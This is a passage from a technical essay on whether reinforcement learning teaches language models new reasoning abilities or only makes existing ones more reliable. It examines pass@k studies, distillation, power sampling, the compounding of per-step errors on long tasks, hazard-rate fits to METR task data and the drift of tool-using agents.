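They then grouped the training problems by how many of the base model's 256 answers were correct. The smaller model's success rate rose by an average of 37 points on problems the base model had got right 65 to 128 times, 25 points on those it had got right 17 to 64 times, and about half a point on those it had got right at most four times.

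Kim and colleagues trace this to the all-failed groups. A typical batch mixes hard and easier problems. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, only the easier problems affect the update, and that update may make a correct answer to the hard one even less likely, especially in a small model with little spare capacity.

There is better evidence that training does little for hard problems than that it makes the model worse at them. Among the 500 test problems, the base model had solved 18 between one and four times in 256 attempts. The trained model never solved three of those 18, but an unchanged model could do the same. A problem with one success in 256 attempts has a success rate of perhaps 0.4 percent, and a second round of 256 attempts would contain no success more than a third of the time. If the 18 problems were spread evenly between one and four successes, chance alone would leave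 two or three of them unsolved in the second round.

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues counts against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing correct answers more common. They trained the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers to each training problem, which should have had a similar effect if that view were right. Pass@1 rose by 11 points on the training problems but by only 0.8 points on the test problems, from 62.6 to 63.4 percent. When they trained the base model on the reinforced model's answers instead, it reached 74.2 percent on the test problems, almost matching the reinforced model.

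They infer that reinforcement learning produced good answers that were absent from the base model's output. The experiment shows that the reinforced model's correct answers made better teaching material. But the base model may have produced equally good answers rarely, mixed with poor answers that happened to end in the right number. This procedure selected answers only once, whereas reinforcement learning selects over many rounds, each starting from an improved model.

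### From crossing curves to "nothing new"

The argument from the pass@k curves is short: with enough attempts the base model solves more problems than the trained one, so training added nothing new. It takes for granted that one success in a few hundred attempts counts as being able to solve a problem. It also needs four further premises:

- The base model's extra successes at high k come from sound work and not from luck.
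- The base model overtakes the trained one on tasks in general, and not only on some of them.
- A trained model that solves fewer problems in total has not learned to solve any new ones.
- Training runs of this size are a fair guide to what reinforcement learning can do.

Wen and colleagues counted only answers with sound reasoning and found that luck explains part of the base model's lead in mathematics. Luck does not explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read every correct answer to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5 percent. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems a model could guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model also overtook the trained one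 in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests. These checks show that many rare successes are not lucky guesses, but the AIME counts are too small to show which model has more of them.

Whether the base model overtakes the trained model depends on the task. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms, and all six trained models beat the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, which was outside their training material. They scored 96.4 to 97.4 percent against the base model's 96.2, a lead of one to six problems out of 500 on a benchmark where the base model had little room to improve. On new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six were slightly ahead of the base model and three were slightly behind. A larger k could change the order.

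The counterexamples are clearer outside mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on Guru, a collection of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, code simulation and questions about tables. The pass@k pattern varied with the task, the model's size and settings such as temperature. On the Zebra Puzzle, a logic puzzle about finding an arrangement that fits a list of constraints, training raised pass@k above the base model's for both sizes.

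Cheng and colleagues think the difference depends on what the base model has already seen. Mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining data, and models improved in these fields even when the reinforcement learning used problems from another field. Logic, simulation and tables are less common, and models improved substantially on them only after training on the same kind of problem. If they are right, studies limited to mathematics and programming would tend to find that reinforcement learning elicits ability the model already has, because pretraining has left the least to learn in those fields. But synthetic puzzles test narrow skills, so gains on them do not show how widely such learning extends.

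A model can also learn to solve new problems while its total coverage falls. For any one problem, pass@k depends only on p, so the base model can overtake the trained model at high k only if training has lowered p on some problems while raising it on others. This can happen when the model stops varying its approach. Suppose a base model picks at random between algebra and geometry. Algebra solves 40 percent of the problems, geometry solves a different 40 percent, and neither solves the remaining 20. The model's pass@1 is 40 percent and its pass@8 is close to 80. Training then makes the model use algebra every time and improves its algebra, so that it solves 50 percent of the problems, including half of those that neither method could solve before. Both scores are now 50 percent, which means pass@8 has fallen by about 30 points.

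Yue and colleagues tested part of this explanation by raising the temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied, token by token, as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so less random word choice is not the whole cause. The test doesn't establish that the trained model kept all its approaches, since a higher temperature may not bring back a method that training has made very unlikely. Their lists of solved problems are better evidence, because the trained model solved no AIME problem that the base model had not, though that comparison covers only 30 problems.

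Distillation shows that a model can learn from another model without its pass@k rising at high k. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on solutions written by a much stronger one, QwQ-32B, using only problems that the small model already solved occasionally. Pass@1 rose from 60 to 68 percent, but the pass@k curves of the base and trained models converged and then crossed, as they do after reinforcement learning. A similar model, trained on some 800,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@256 of 70 percent on the 2025 AIME, against 56.7 percent for its base model. Pass@k at high k can therefore rise when a model learns something new, but it did not reflect the way of reasoning that the small model had learned from QwQ-32B.

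The effect of scale is harder to test, because the largest developers do not publish matched pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. One informal calculation, posted online soon after the study by Yue and colleagues, compared time horizons instead. At pass@1, the 50 percent horizon was 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 39 minutes for o1, one of OpenAI's first models to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a 7.8-fold increase. At pass@8, the horizon grew 6.3-fold, from 24 to 151 minutes.

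For a single task, a 50 percent chance at pass@8 corresponds to a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt. If o1 had only become more reliable at tasks that GPT-4 already solved occasionally, the pass@8 horizon would have grown much less than the pass@1 horizon. It grew almost as much, so o1 sometimes succeeded at tasks that GPT-4 hardly ever completed. The calculation was rough, and Claude 3.7 did worse than o1 on it. OpenAI also did not train o1 from GPT-4, so better pretraining could account for some or all of the growth. The comparison suggests that recent progress was more than a gain in reliability, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused the rest.

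### Which failures training corrects

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, offer a way to trace a gain in pass@1 to its sources. They sample a model's own answers, keep a correct one for each chosen problem, and train the model to reproduce it. Like reinforcement learning, this method selects successes, but it does so only once and does not train the model against its failures.

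They give the untrained model one direct answer per problem, taking the most probable token at each step, and then draw eight random samples. This sorts the problems into three states:

- Solved: the direct answer is correct.
- Recovered: the direct answer is wrong, but at least one of the eight samples is correct.
- Unreached: the direct answer and all eight samples are wrong.

After training, they check the direct answers again on problems that training did not use. Every change in pass@1 must then come from one of three places:

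change in pass@1 = (share recovered × fraction corrected) + (share unreached × fraction corrected) − (share solved × fraction now wrong).

This is simple accounting and holds exactly. The table applies it to LogiQA 2.0, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, using the rates that Liu and colleagues report for three models trained only on recovered problems. Scores are percentages, and contributions are in percentage points.

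| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@8 before | From recovered failures | From unreached failures | From regressions | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 76.8 | +14.6 | +7.2 | −9.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.3 | 54.9 | +3.6 | +4.6 | −3.6 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 70.7 | +0.9 | +1.8 | −2.5 | 68.8 |

Models with a larger gap between pass@1 and pass@8 gained more. Llama had a gap of 26 points and gained 12. Qwen already solved in one attempt nearly everything it could solve in eight, and it gained almost nothing. The order was the same on ReClor, a second logic benchmark, where Llama gained 15.3 points, Mistral 5.5 and Qwen 0.3. This fits the elicitation view, since training on a model's own successes helps most when the model can solve many problems but not reliably.

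The unreached column does not fit this explanation as neatly. A third of Llama's corrected failures, and more than half of Mistral's, were on problems where eight samples had found no correct answer. But a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail all eight samples about two times out of three, so the models could probably already solve many of the unreached problems occasionally. Some corrections were also lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple-choice. In an earlier run with Llama, Liu and colleagues estimated how many corrections would remain if they shuffled the trained model's answers among comparable problems. The model corrected 51 percent of recovered failures, against 22 percent after shuffling, and 17 percent of unreached failures, against 11 percent after shuffling.

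They also tried to teach problems that sampling had not solved. Using an answer key, they filled the same number of training slots with failures chosen regardless of whether sampling had solved them, so about half were unreached. The model corrected more unreached failures but forgot many more problems it had solved before. Its pass@1 was 9.5 points lower on LogiQA and 6.9 points lower on ReClor than with recovered failures alone. Most of the ReClor deficit disappeared when the training also included problems that the model already solved. The competition between easy and hard problems that Kim and colleagues describe may therefore depend partly on what else is in the training mix.

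### Starting from problems with no successes

If groups of attempts that all fail stop reinforcement learning from reaching harder problems, one remedy is to supply a few successes from outside. In June 2026, Cai and colleagues built a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, around this idea. They sampled 256 answers to each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. Problems with no success formed the hardest group, called Beyond.

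They next chose 20 to 43 problems, some from Beyond and some that the model had solved only after many attempts, and had a stronger model write worked solutions. They trained the model briefly on these solutions, then ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that included some the model could already solve. They then sampled again and repeated the cycle, three times in all. The worked solutions were meant to raise the success rate on problems near the edge of the model's ability just enough above zero for mixed groups to appear.

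Cai and colleagues tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME and on MATH500. On average across models and benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

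The base models would probably have solved some of the 226 in a second round of 256 attempts, since rare successes can be missed by chance. The drop from 538 to 350 is much too large to come from chance alone. The low scores of the starting models are a bigger problem. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7 percent of MATH500 in one attempt here, against 34.5 percent in the tests by Yue and colleagues. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning solved only 15 percent. Scores this low suggest that something in the test conditions, such as a limit on answer length or the wording of the prompt, held the models back, and training may have removed part of that handicap without teaching any mathematics. Cai and colleagues' pass@1 figures also differ between their tables, so the pass@256 results deserve more weight.

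The average of −0.5 points for ordinary GRPO combines widely different results. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO without any teacher raised pass@256 by 13 points on the 2024 AIME, 24 on the 2025 AIME and 5 on MATH500, beating the curriculum on the last two. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered pass@256 by 10 to 18 points. These opposite results, from models of similar size trained by the same method on the same kind of problems, make it hard to defend any general rule that reinforcement learning widens or narrows what a model can solve.

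The curriculum relied on examples from an outside teacher, so its success does not show that reinforcement learning finds new solutions unaided. Cai and colleagues compare the base model, ordinary GRPO and the full procedure, so their results cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the reinforcement that followed. But each round used only 20 to 43 worked solutions, compared with 800,000 answers in the distillation example. The limit set by all-failed groups may therefore be easy to overcome when a stronger model or a person can solve a few of the hard problems.

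### Sampling the base model differently

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to sharpen that distribution directly, without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They took the probability that the base model gives to each complete answer, raised it to a power α greater than 1, and sampled answers in proportion to the result. This shifts probability toward the answers the base model already favors.

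Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it works on one token at a time. Suppose an answer begins with either A or B. A has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. B has a probability of 0.6, split evenly among three continuations of 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.4 and 0.6, so it chooses B 69 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead favours the single most likely complete answer, which begins with A. A gets a weight of 0.16 and B a total of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A is chosen 57 percent of the time.

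No one can list every possible answer to compute these weights, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated revision. The model writes a passage, the algorithm picks a random point in the text, and the model rewrites everything after it. Depending on how probable the old and new versions are under the base model, the algorithm keeps the new one either always or with some probability. After enough revisions of each block, it adds another block and repeats the process. This uses no verifier and doesn't change the model's parameters, but it takes extra computing on every question.

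Karan and Du compared their sampler, applied to three small models, with versions of those models trained with GRPO. When each method gave a single final answer, the sampler nearly matched the trained models on MATH500, which is similar to the material GRPO had trained on. It often did better on programming problems and general requests, which lay outside that training. Its pass@k was also well above that of the trained models, because its answers did not lose variety. For these benchmarks, this is good evidence that much of what GRPO adds to pass@1 was already present in the probabilities the base model assigns to its answers. It also weakens the inference that Kim and colleagues draw from their failed attempt to train a model on its own correct answers, since sampling differently from the same kind of model recovered most of the gain.

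The unscrambling exercise from the first section shows how much sharpening can raise a success rate. Suppose, to simplify, that the 1 percent of correct answers is a single function, and that the other 99 percent is spread evenly over 9,900 wrong functions, each with a probability of 0.01 percent. Sharpening with α = 2 raises the success rate to about 50 percent, and α = 3 raises it to 99 percent. Sharpening adds no information about which function is right. The correct function was already the most likely single answer, but ordinary sampling rarely picked it because there were so many wrong ones.

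If half of the model's answers are instead the same wrong function, sharpening with α = 3 reduces the correct function's share from 1 percent to less than 1 in 100,000, because sharpening favours the answers the model already gives most often. GRPO with a working set of tests would still raise the success rate, since about one group in 13 would contain a correct function and the tests would identify it.

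## How errors compound over long tasks

The unscrambling exercise requires one short function, but fixing a bug in a large program or processing an insurance claim takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. A model can therefore be fairly good at every step of such a task and still almost never succeed.

### The product rule

Suppose a task has n steps and the model must get all of them right. It gets the first step right with probability s_1. In those attempts it goes on to the second step and gets that right with probability s_2, so both go right with probability s_1 × s_2. Carrying on to the last step gives the success rate for the whole task:

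p = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n.

If every step has the same success rate s, this is p = s^n. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with the steps of one task in place of repeated tasks.

The rule assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. It also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a step's success rate is the same whatever happened earlier. A tester needs the steps to be independent to measure each one separately and multiply the results.

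In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Tsinghua paper: Does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, Thomas Kwa applied the rule to the study by Yue and colleagues. Kwa is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its success rate is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A tester who drew 1,024 answers would have a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a success, and would need about 4.8 million answers for a 99 percent chance. Kwa argued that no one would sample that many, yet a trained model might do the task reliably.

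Running the rule backwards gives the step success rate that a model needs for a given overall result, s = p^(1/n).

| Steps | Step success rate for 1% overall | For 50% overall | For 99% overall | Fall in step error between 1% and 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% | 99 times |
| 5 | 39.8% | 87.1% | 99.80% | 300 times |
| 20 | 79.4% | 96.6% | 99.95% | 409 times |
| 100 | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 448 times |

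A model that completes 1 percent of 20-step tasks makes a mistake on about one step in five. To complete 99 percent, it can make a mistake on only one step in 2,000. Raising the completion rate from 1 to 50 percent requires cutting the error rate per step sixfold, and raising it from 50 to 99 percent requires cutting it a further 68-fold.

Whether the improvement in the table looks like a new capability depends on what is tested. Testing the steps one at a time would show that the model already got each of them right 79 percent of the time, so the rest of the gain would look like reliability. Testing only the whole task would show the same training taking the model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

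### Training on single steps

Wang and colleagues base their case for new capabilities on this compounding. In their five-step example, training raises the success rate of each step from 30 to 70 percent. The success rate for the whole task then rises from 0.24 to 16.8 percent, above their 12.5 percent threshold for a feasible task. Training on the steps separately gives the model successes to learn from, which it would rarely get by practising the whole task.

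To test the idea, they trained models on single steps and then evaluated them on chains of steps. They used made-up algebra so that the models could not recall answers from pretraining. There were four systems, each with a rule for combining two items into one. In one system, an item is three letters standing for the rotors of a cipher machine. The model adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z, so "A, C, Z" combined with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". The other three systems use coded movements along a line, knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and moves on a Rubik's cube.

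The training set had 12,800 problems with one operation each. The test set had 800 problems, split evenly among chains of two, three, four and five operations. Wang and colleagues trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, then sampled 128 answers to each test problem before and after training.

After training, 22.6 percent of the test problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts became feasible, with an average success rate of 60 percent. By the product rule, a 60 percent success rate on a chain of five operations means that the model gets each one right about 90 percent of the time.

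They also checked the product rule directly by giving the models each operation of a chain separately, along with the correct result of the previous one, and multiplying the success rates. These products correlated with the success rates on whole chains, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

A high correlation is limited evidence for the rule, because the correlation would be perfect even if success on whole chains were always half of what the product predicts. Longer chains also lower both predicted and measured success, so some correlation would appear even if the rule were only roughly right. But the models got better at chains without practising them, as the argument predicts.

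The "never solved" set probably also includes problems that the base models could solve occasionally, since a model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time can easily fail all 128 attempts. Going from 0.5 to 60 percent is a large gain, but Yue and colleagues would call it better access to an ability the model already had.

Part of the gain may have another explanation. In the training curves, average reward on single operations started near zero, so early in training the models failed most of the steps they were supposed to know already. The unfamiliar rules may have been hard at first, or the models may often have written their answers in the wrong form, since the verifier accepted only an exact match. If form was the problem, correcting it on single operations would also correct it on chains, making the chains feasible without any improvement in reasoning.

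The models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and the problems were much simpler than most real work. An algebraic expression lists the operations to carry out, so the model does not have to work out the steps. Someone fixing a large program has to decide what to look at next, and that decision may be the hardest step. After training, the Llama and Gemma models also lost mastery of some single operations, while the Qwen models lost mastery of few.

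### Whether the gains reach a ceiling

One commenter under Kwa's post accepted the arithmetic but doubted that it mattered much. If reinforcement learning only makes known steps reliable, progress stops once they all are. This ceiling is far higher for long tasks than for single steps, but the commenter saw no reason to think that the tasks below it would include anything transformative.

The product rule supports the objection. If 19 steps of a 20-step task each succeed 99.95 percent of the time and the last succeeds one time in a million, the whole task succeeds about one time in a million. Perfecting the other 19 steps would barely help, because the task cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step.

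Another commenter replied that training does not draw on a fixed set of attempts, because each round samples from a model that earlier rounds have changed. Taking an ability from one success in an enormous number of attempts to success on the first is therefore a much bigger change than the phrase "making it reliable" suggests.

Practice on short tasks could make longer ones trainable. GRPO learns only from mixed groups of attempts, which contain both successes and failures. A model that gets each step right half the time almost never produces a mixed group on a 20-step task. On three-step tasks, it succeeds 12.5 percent of the time, and about two in three groups of eight are mixed. If practice on three-step tasks raises the step success rate to 90 percent, the model completes 20-step tasks 12 percent of the time, so these tasks now provide about as much training signal as the three-step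 tasks did. At 99 percent per step, tasks with about 200 steps provide a similar signal. Each tenfold cut in step errors lets training work on tasks about ten times as long.

This calculation answers the worry that gains would soon run out because the model had too few successes to learn from. It does not remove the ceiling, because it assumes that longer tasks consist of the same kinds of step as shorter ones. The height of the ceiling depends on how many valuable tasks are long sequences of familiar steps and how many need a step the model almost never gets right. Neither commenter offered evidence on that.

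### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

If tasks are sequences of independent steps, a model's success rate should fall in a particular way as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, looked for this pattern in METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software, which includes how long skilled people took to do each one.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed his method from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate is constant. A model then has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. If T is the length of task that it completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

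p = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. This explains how a model can manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour task that is simply two eight-hour tasks in a row, a puzzle Ord raises about time horizons.

Ord's formula can also be used to calculate the horizon at one success rate from the horizon at another. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

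His curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted the data about as well as the one METR used, which has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are sequences of parts that must all succeed, and that current models are poor at recovering from mistakes. But he made the comparison by eye and called for a formal test.

A constant hazard rate could result from either chance errors or gaps in ability. Suppose a model fails 2 percent of steps. It might have a 2 percent chance of failing each step, or it might always fail one kind of step that makes up 2 percent of all steps. In both cases it completes about half of all 35-step tasks, and its success rate falls with task length in the same way. As with the two benchmark models in the first section, only repeated attempts at the same tasks would distinguish the two cases.

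In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change. Its formula is

p = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k controls how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The rate falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1.

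Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones. For people who did the same tasks, k was about 0.37. Better models had a much larger λ but no lower k. He concluded that progress had cut the overall rate of failure without making models more like people, who seldom fail once they are well into a task.

The next table shows what k does to the success rates of three hypothetical performers with the same 50 percent horizon.

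| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| One tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25.0% | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

A lower k means more successes on very long tasks but more failures on short ones, so high reliability is harder to reach than Ord's first model suggested. With k at 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50 percent horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant hazard rate. A model that completes four-hour tasks half the time would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of about 12 seconds, rather than three and a half minutes under a constant hazard rate.

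Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that models probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone had not convinced him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Neither Ord nor Hamilton could say which curve is right at high success rates. The Weibull and METR's own curve, a log-logistic, fit the data almost equally well, and each fits better for seven of the 14 language models. Yet the 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible, and concludes that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure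 rates of around 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks.

A value of k below 1 also does not prove that models recover from their mistakes. METR's data compares success rates on different tasks, some short and some long, and does not record when a model fails within a task. Ord warned in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half 30 minutes. The average success rate is 55 percent on one-hour tasks and 38 percent on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were constant across all tasks, the two-hour rate would be 55 percent squared, or 30 percent. The hazard rate therefore seems to fall with length even though it is constant for each kind of task.

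The same effect may explain some of the difference between people and models, because the human curve combines people of different ability, while each model has its own curve. Ord suggested this in 2025, when he noticed that the human success rate was still above 20 percent at 12 hours, compared with the roughly 6 percent that a constant hazard rate predicted.

### Recovery and correlated errors

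A model that notices a mistake and fixes it can do much better than the product rule predicts from its raw errors. Suppose it makes a mistake on a fraction e of steps and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes. The chance that a step ends in a lasting error is e(1 − r), and the success rate over n steps is

p = (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

A model that makes a mistake on one step in 20 and repairs none completes 36 percent of 20-step tasks. If it repairs four mistakes in five, it completes 82 percent, and if it repairs 99 in 100, it completes 99 percent. Repairs can therefore account for much of the roughly 400-fold fall in errors that separates rare from reliable success on a 20-step task. A model can get there by cutting its mistakes from about 20 to 5 percent of steps and learning to repair 99 percent of those that remain. One way to catch mistakes is for the model or a separate verifier to check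 the work between steps.

When a single lasting error ruins a task, success on the whole task is more likely than the product rule predicts if errors tend to cluster in the same attempts. Suppose that in half of its attempts a model understands the task and gets every step right, while in the other half it gets each step right 90 percent of the time. Its average step success rate is 95 percent, so the product rule predicts a 36 percent success rate over 20 steps. The actual rate is 56 percent, because the mistakes are concentrated in attempts that were likely to fail anyway.

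Clustered errors make failure more likely when a model can recover from one error but not from several close together. Suppose a 20-step attempt fails only if two errors occur in a row, and 5 percent of steps go wrong. If the errors are independent, 96 percent of attempts succeed. If one error raises the chance of another on the next step to 25 percent, while the overall error rate stays at 5 percent, only 83 percent succeed.

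### Measured success on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks to measure how success falls with task length. The tasks covered software engineering, web research and document processing, and would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times under each of two control programs, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler program, average pass@1 fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 59.8 percent on medium ones and 50.5 percent on long ones, and was 52.1 percent on very long ones.

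Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They treat a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long one as four. Qwen3 30B completes 75.8 percent of short tasks, so it should complete 0.758^4, or 33 percent, of long ones, but it completed only 22.2 percent. They attribute the gap to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused.

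The rest of their data supports the opposite conclusion. The table gives pass@1, in percent, for three of the models, with the product-rule prediction below each. The predictions use the same doubling, so a very long task counts as eight short ones.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, measured | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, predicted | 92.9 | 86.3 | 74.5 | 55.5 |
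| Qwen3 30B, measured | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, predicted | 75.8 | 57.5 | 33.0 | 10.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, measured | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Mistral Nemo, predicted | 53.5 | 28.6 | 8.2 | 0.7 |

Six of the ten models fall below the prediction on medium tasks, one of them barely, but only two do on long tasks and none do on very long tasks. The multiples also favor the claim. Long tasks take a person 30 to 120 minutes and short ones at most five, so a long task is at least six times as long as a short one. Larger multiples would lower the predictions, and nearly every model would beat them. Over the full range, success falls more slowly than the product rule predicts, as Hamilton found in METR's data. Correlated errors would not explain a faster fall anyway if one lasting error ruins the task.

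Khanal and colleagues cite runs that end before the first part of the task is complete as further evidence of correlated errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1 percent of runs on short tasks to 25 percent on very long ones. But errors have had little time to build up that early in a run. The increase suggests that long tasks start with harder steps, in which case they are not just several short tasks in a row.

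The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Khanal and colleagues also scored each run by the share of the task it completed, weighted by importance. From short to very long tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from a model, whereas a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. The n in the product rule is the number of steps that can go wrong, and the time a person needs is only a rough guide to it.

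The test conditions probably caused some of the decline. The control program stopped a run after a set number of steps or 120,000 tokens of input, and long tasks are more likely to hit these limits. Khanal and colleagues also left out the leading commercial models, and more capable models may decline differently.

They recommend splitting long tasks into short segments and starting the model afresh on each. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8 percent to 92.9 percent, its rate on short tasks. But under the product rule, eight segments at 92.9 percent each would all succeed only 55 percent of the time, which is worse than without splitting. Splitting helps when something checks each segment and repeats the failed ones.

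### How a run goes wrong

Success rates for whole tasks do not show where in a run a model starts to go wrong. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studies this using records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which models use software such as calendars, online shops and databases. Its tasks average about 20 rounds of tool use. The records cover 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times.

Lee had results from all three runs for 2,286 pairs of a model and a task. The model succeeded every time in 12.5 percent of pairs, failed every time in 65 percent, and had mixed results in 22.5 percent. If every pair had the overall success rate of about 24 percent, chance would have produced mixed results in 54 percent of them. Success therefore depended mostly on which model was attempting which task, and less on luck. In terms of the earlier example, the models behave more as if they always fail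 at certain steps than as if every step carries the same small risk.

Lee attributes the results of pairs that always failed to a lack of capability and those of mixed pairs to a lack of reliability. Three runs are too few to tell these causes apart, since a model with a 10 percent success rate fails all three about 73 percent of the time.

Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. He scored how closely each run's tools matched the list, on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. He estimates that a difference of this size goes with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of success.

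The difference between successful and failed runs appeared late. A tenth of the way through, both matched the list equally well. The difference was 0.012 at the halfway point, too small to distinguish from chance, then 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Lee concludes that runs drift off course gradually and that no single early mistake decides the outcome.

Drift also makes further drift more likely. A model uses a tool that is not on the list in about 18 percent of its calls. After one such call, the chance that the next is also off the list rises by 22.7 percentage points (24.7 in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones). So errors do seem to cluster, but they cluster nearly as much in successful runs as in failed ones, which suggests that models often recover. Some of the clustering may be harmless, since a model that needs an unusual tool will often call it several times in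 a row.

Failure may cause part of the late difference rather than result from it. A run that gets stuck never reaches the tools that complete the task, such as the one that sends the final email, so it matches the list less well at the end whatever went wrong. Lee acknowledges that the study is observational and that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both its choice of tools and its success. He proposes an experiment that copies runs at the three-quarter mark and steers one copy of each back towards the usual tools.

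Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that match the list least well at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 percent, but no one has tested this. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would match the list as closely as successful runs do, when they could just as well drift again.

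## When repeated attempts can replace reliability

Lee's proposal to restart runs that have drifted tries to make up for an unreliable model by trying again. Taken further, the idea implies that a 1 percent success rate is as good as 99 percent, because the user of the untrained model can repeat the request until a working function appears. This is true under four conditions:

- Someone can recognise a success, and each check costs little compared with the value of the result.
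- A failed attempt does no lasting harm and leaves the user free to try again.
- The success rate is high enough for the expected number of attempts to fit the user's budget and deadline.
- Attempts differ from one another, so a new one has a real chance of avoiding the last one's mistake.

### What one success costs

A model with a success rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one success. If each attempt costs a and each check costs v, the expected cost of one success is

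(a + v) / p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) uses this formula without a term for checking, because it compares models on benchmarks with known answers. It also counts a human expert as an option, so the cost of a correct answer never exceeds the expert's fee. On the 2024 AIME problems, using either Llama-3.1-8B or an expert, whichever was cheaper for each problem, cost an average of $15.33 per correct answer. Replacing Llama with OpenAI's o3-mini reduced the average to $2.03. Reasoning models like o3-mini cost more per token, but on hard problems their higher success rates more than made up for it.

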